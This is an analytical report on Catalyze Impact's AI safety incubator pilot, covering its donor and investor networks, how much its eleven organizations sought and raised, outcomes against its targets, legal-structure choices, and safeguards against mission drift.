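Catalyze had little money of its own to give founders, so it built two networks of funders. The Seed Funding Circle is for donors who can give at least $15,000 a year to new nonprofits. The Investor Network is for venture capitalists and angel investors (individuals who put their own money into young companies) who can invest at least $20,000 a year.

Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*, a December 2024 invitation to donors and investors, sets out the rules. Each nonprofit round presents three to six organizations, mostly from the incubator. Circle members can choose which ones to fund or defer to regrantors, independent experts who decide where other people's money goes. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) compares regrantors to part-time program officers at a foundation. Members don't have to give in any particular round. Companies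 pitch to the Investor Network at a separate event, typically before they have received any investment.

Catalyze expected to hold two rounds a year, each taking two to ten hours of a member's time. It scheduled both the nonprofit round and the company pitches for early February 2025, right after the pilot's month in London. It asked donors and investors to get in touch by 10 January so that they could meet people beforehand.

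Catalyze thought that $50,000 to $300,000 from the network could get a new organization started. Four donors giving the $15,000 minimum could fund one organization at the bottom of that range. Funding six at the top would take 120 such donors, or $1.8 million in total, so the circle depends heavily on a few members who can give much more.

BlueDot Impact has a simpler arrangement for its five-day Incubator Week. Founders pitch to BlueDot itself, which can pay out a grant of up to $200,000 within two weeks because it has raised $71 million. Having only one funder to convince is faster, but founders have no other funder there to turn to if BlueDot dislikes the idea. Catalyze's circle is better suited to an unusual project that one donor loves and the others don't understand, provided that donor can afford to fund it.

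### What the founders asked for

When Catalyze Impact introduced the eleven organizations in March 2025, it listed their legal forms and how much money most of them wanted.

| Organization | Work | Legal form | Money sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Tests safeguards against AI models that try to evade them | Probably nonprofit | $400,000 |
| Jacques Thibodeau's company, then in secret | Automates safety research | Public benefit corporation | $400,000 |
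| TamperSec | Builds tamper-detecting boxes for AI hardware | Ordinary company | Up to $1.5 million, plus $500,000 for a transparency project |
| Netholabs | Records mouse brains in order to emulate them | Ordinary company | No amount given |
| More Light | Protects whistleblowers at AI companies | Nonprofit | About $700,000 |
| Lyra Research | Automates safety research | Probably nonprofit | $100,000 |
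| Luthien | Turns AI control research into usable software | Nonprofit | $500,000 |
| Live Theory | Develops a new research method | Nonprofit for the time being | $100,000–500,000 |
| Anchor Research | Tests AI agents over days or weeks | Probably nonprofit | $50,000–200,000 |
| Aintelope | Looks for alignment techniques in biology | Nonprofit | 475,000, currency not given |
| AI Leadership Collective | Runs fellowships for AI company employees | Nonprofit | $264,000 for six months |

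Eight of the eleven organizations were nonprofits or expected to become nonprofits, too many for one round of three to six proposals. Some must have waited, looked elsewhere or joined an unusually large round. Four of the eight also wanted more than $300,000, so they would probably have needed other donors even after a successful pitch to the circle.

### What they raised

Catalyze has published amounts for only three organizations, which it chose as promising examples. In Alexandra Bos's report on the pilot, Catalyze credited its Seed Funding Circle with nearly $190,000 for Luthien, 38% of what Luthien was seeking, and $15,000 for Wiser Human, less than 4% of what it was seeking. Catalyze also said that members of the circle had provided $110,000 for Coordinal Research, which was formed by merging Lyra Research and Thibodeau's company. That was about a fifth of what Coordinal's two founders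 had sought separately. Cecilia Callas of AI Leadership Collective also reported seed funding, but gave no amount.

Most of Luthien's money came from one professional funder. In late March 2025, Luthien (2025) reported having raised about $160,000, including a one-time grant of $150,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Dhyani later reported a total of about $187,000 in *Luthien*, including the same grant. This is almost certainly the "nearly" $190,000 that Catalyze reported, so the fund supplied four-fifths of it and individual donors about $37,000.

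Catalyze may still deserve credit for the grant. The fund could have belonged to the circle or met Jai Dhyani through it, but neither Catalyze nor Dhyani has explained the connection. Ryan Kidd, Catalyze's advisor, whose program MATS had trained Dhyani, appears to have been one of the other donors. Austin Chen of Manifund asked Kidd in a comment what had motivated the grant.

Coordinal's funding also came indirectly. Mehta's Manifund account shows donations of $85,000 and $25,000 to the project, which together match Catalyze's figure. Smaller gifts brought the total to about $125,000. According to Mehta, one funder had turned down both founders when they pitched separately at Catalyze. In April 2025, someone from a coworking space put Mehta back in touch with this funder, and an email then led to an agreement.

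Mehta conceded that the original pitches weren't great. Catalyze had given the founders a first chance to pitch, which probably made the later email easier to write, but that round ended in rejection.

These amounts don't last long. More than half of Coordinal's $125,000 went to computing and contractors, and Mehta calculated that the rest would cover two Bay Area salaries for at most six months. Dhyani at first thought another $5,000 would be enough to hire a second person with reasonable confidence, but by May, after budgeting for the coming year, had raised that figure to $100,000.

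Mehta now suspects that a grant too small for the work can do more harm than good, because it keeps founders trying without letting them succeed. This is a serious worry for a circle whose grants can start at $50,000, but less so if the founders treat the money as funding for a short test and agree in advance on what would make them stop.

### Results against the 2023 targets

Catalyze's 2023 plan called for at least 30% of incubated organizations to raise more than $1 million each within a year, which means at least four of the eleven organizations. The year ended around February 2026, and there is no public evidence that four had raised that much by then.

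Catalyze said on its program page in March 2026 that most of the roughly 15 organizations it had incubated had raised six or seven figures. This is encouraging, but six or seven figures means anything from $100,000 to just under $10 million, and some of the organizations were not in the pilot. If eight organizations had raised $100,000 each and one had raised $1 million, the description would be accurate, but they would still be far short of the target.

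Of the three examples, only Luthien is known to have raised much more. A later version of its funding page includes a $30,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Dhyani's Manifund account shows a further donation of $125,000. Luthien therefore probably raised more than $300,000 in total, well short of $1 million. TamperSec and Netholabs, the two companies most likely to need millions, do not seem to have announced later funding rounds, though either may have raised money privately.

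The 2023 plan allowed more time for research. Its target of four conference papers has a two-year deadline, which falls around February 2027, so it is too early to say whether the pilot has missed it.

Even if Catalyze had met the funding target, it would be hard to tell how much of the money was due to the program. TamperSec had several other backers. Netholabs already had two research facilities and experience managing grants. Dhyani had more than ten years of experience in machine learning engineering and had co-written RE-Bench, a well-known test of AI agents' research ability. Such a founder might well have raised $150,000 without an incubator. Catalyze had also picked its participants from more than 200 applicants, presumably favoring people who would also appeal to donors.

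BlueDot's record has the same problem. BlueDot reports that 50 past participants have raised more than $10 million from outside funders, much more than Catalyze has documented, but it does not say how that money is distributed or which of them had already arranged funding.

Some of the money may also have been drawn away from other safety projects. If the Tactical Opportunities Fund had not backed Luthien, it would probably have given the $150,000 to someone else in the field. Money from donors new to AI safety funding would be a clearer gain, and it would be useful for Catalyze to report how much of the circle's money comes from them.

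The two best-funded examples, Coordinal and Luthien, have both closed. Coordinal wound down in 2026 after the grantmaker Coefficient Giving declined its request for $1 million, citing insufficient research experience. About $30,000 of Luthien's remaining money went to Dhyani's next project, according to Separatrix's *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs*. The new project studies how to make honesty and cooperation between people and AI systems more likely, and grew partly out of Dhyani's experience at Luthien. This is a benefit of funding Luthien that the amount of money raised doesn't measure.

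### Choosing a legal form

Catalyze let participants choose their legal structure, and the choice largely determines who can fund them. A nonprofit can take donations, but it has no owners and cannot sell shares. An ordinary company can raise money by selling shares to investors, who usually expect a return.

A public benefit corporation is a company with a stated purpose beyond profit. OpenAI, which planned to convert its for-profit arm into one, said such a company must consider both shareholders' interests and the mission. Thibodeau chose this form for the company he was building in secret, and TamperSec expected to switch to it.

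A project can also put off the decision by using a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and manages money on the project's behalf. Anchor Research had one in the United States. The Safe AI Forum, which runs international dialogues on AI safety, began under the research organization FAR.AI and later became an independent nonprofit (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025).

A sponsor can be useful even to a nonprofit. When Luthien wanted to apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, it was still waiting for the US tax authority to recognize it as a charity. Manifund agreed to sponsor it in return for 5% of any grant. The fund then told Dhyani that a pending application would do, but it still asked for proof of charity status on its form, so Dhyani entered Manifund's charity and explained the situation in a note.

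Luthien was still waiting for tax-deductible status in early 2026, when it announced that it was converting to a public benefit corporation (Luthien, 2026). It had joined Seldon Lab, a San Francisco program that accepts only for-profit organizations, and thought grants moved too slowly for the growing market in coding agents. It dealt with its existing donors case by case.

Coordinal Research changed its legal plans more than once. Thibodeau's public benefit corporation merged into a planned nonprofit, but Coordinal told one funder about the change too late and had to reapply in the next round. Later in 2025, Mehta grew tired of the uncertainty and spent a day setting up an ordinary Delaware company through the online service Stripe Atlas.

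The donations Coordinal had received through Manifund then became an investment. Coordinal signed an agreement that would convert the money into shares later and gave Manifund the right to match any better terms offered to other early investors. If someone bought the company, Manifund would divide its proceeds among the original donors' accounts in proportion to their gifts. Mehta also promised to adopt a public benefit structure over the following months, but does not mention doing so in the later account of Coordinal's closure.

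Neither legal form solved the funding problem. Mehta found that investors mostly wanted to fund security software that sits between AI models and their users, while nonprofits had effectively one big funder to convince. This seems to contradict Catalyze's September 2025 claim that funding was available but talented founders were scarce. Both could be true if funders have money but will give it only to people with strong research records. Coefficient Giving cited roughly this reason when it turned Coordinal down.

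Catalyze's legal help is poorly documented. In 2023 it planned to offer legal referrals, but its call for the pilot, Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Incubation Program*, does not include them. None of the four graduates whose testimonials it published mentions legal advice. Founders may have received some during office hours with advisors, but there is no public evidence that Catalyze helped anyone register an organization or obtain charity status. Several had not chosen a legal form by the end of the program, and a few hours of good legal advice might have saved Coordinal a funding round.

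### Keeping a safety organization on safety

A safety organization can end up making AI more capable, either because its research is useful for both safety and capabilities or because investors and customers want something other than safety. Catalyze rated this risk as low in 2023. Kidd was more concerned, and advised Catalyze to weigh each project's benefit to safety against its likely contribution to capabilities, both at selection and during the program.

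Catalyze planned to use the safeguards it had promised in 2023: selecting participants for their values, using protective charters, and helping to choose investors. It also meant to vet board members or suggest ones with a strong interest in safety. A commenter on its call for expressions of interest proposed that it keep an option to buy each organization for a billion dollars, so that founders would gain little from making it worth more than that. This would scare off many venture capitalists, who rely on a few enormous successes to pay for their failures.

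The pilot's call for applications included the selection criterion. The Investor Network also vetted investors to some extent, since Catalyze said it was for people who cared about furthering AI safety. But Catalyze advertised the network partly by citing a market projected to reach $276 billion by 2030, so it was appealing to more than their concern about harm. Catalyze has not reported helping any of the eleven write a charter.

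The two automation projects could speed up other AI research as well as safety research. Thibodeau planned to share some tools only with vetted researchers and organizations, partly for safety and partly to protect the company's competitive advantage. Coordinal Research kept the same basic approach and intended to publish research results but not the system that produced them. That would have limited misuse by outsiders but would not have stopped the company itself from changing course. Mehta later found that startups in a for-profit accelerator had to sacrifice much of their safety vision to attract strong funding.

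Luthien had the charter closest to the kind Catalyze had described, although it did not credit Catalyze with the idea. Its 2026 charter allowed an outside body to elect a director who would guard the mission, but Luthien postponed the appointment and set no deadline. The founders signed pledges to uphold the mission and held shares with seven times the usual voting power. Those shares could have helped them resist pressure from impatient investors, but would not have stopped the founders from abandoning the mission if they changed their minds.

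Netholabs is the clearest case of apparent drift. In March 2025 it described itself as a brain emulation organization dedicated to "preserving and enhancing human agency". Netholabs says on a later version of its homepage that it is "building general intelligence at biological efficiency", and it expects its models to lead to more efficient AI and more capable robots. Some of the change may be marketing, since recordings from living brains are still central to the work, but general intelligence is a capabilities goal. Netholabs was already an established company with its own facilities when it joined the pilot, so Catalyze probably had little influence over its charter or investors, and the most important safeguard was the decision whether to admit it.
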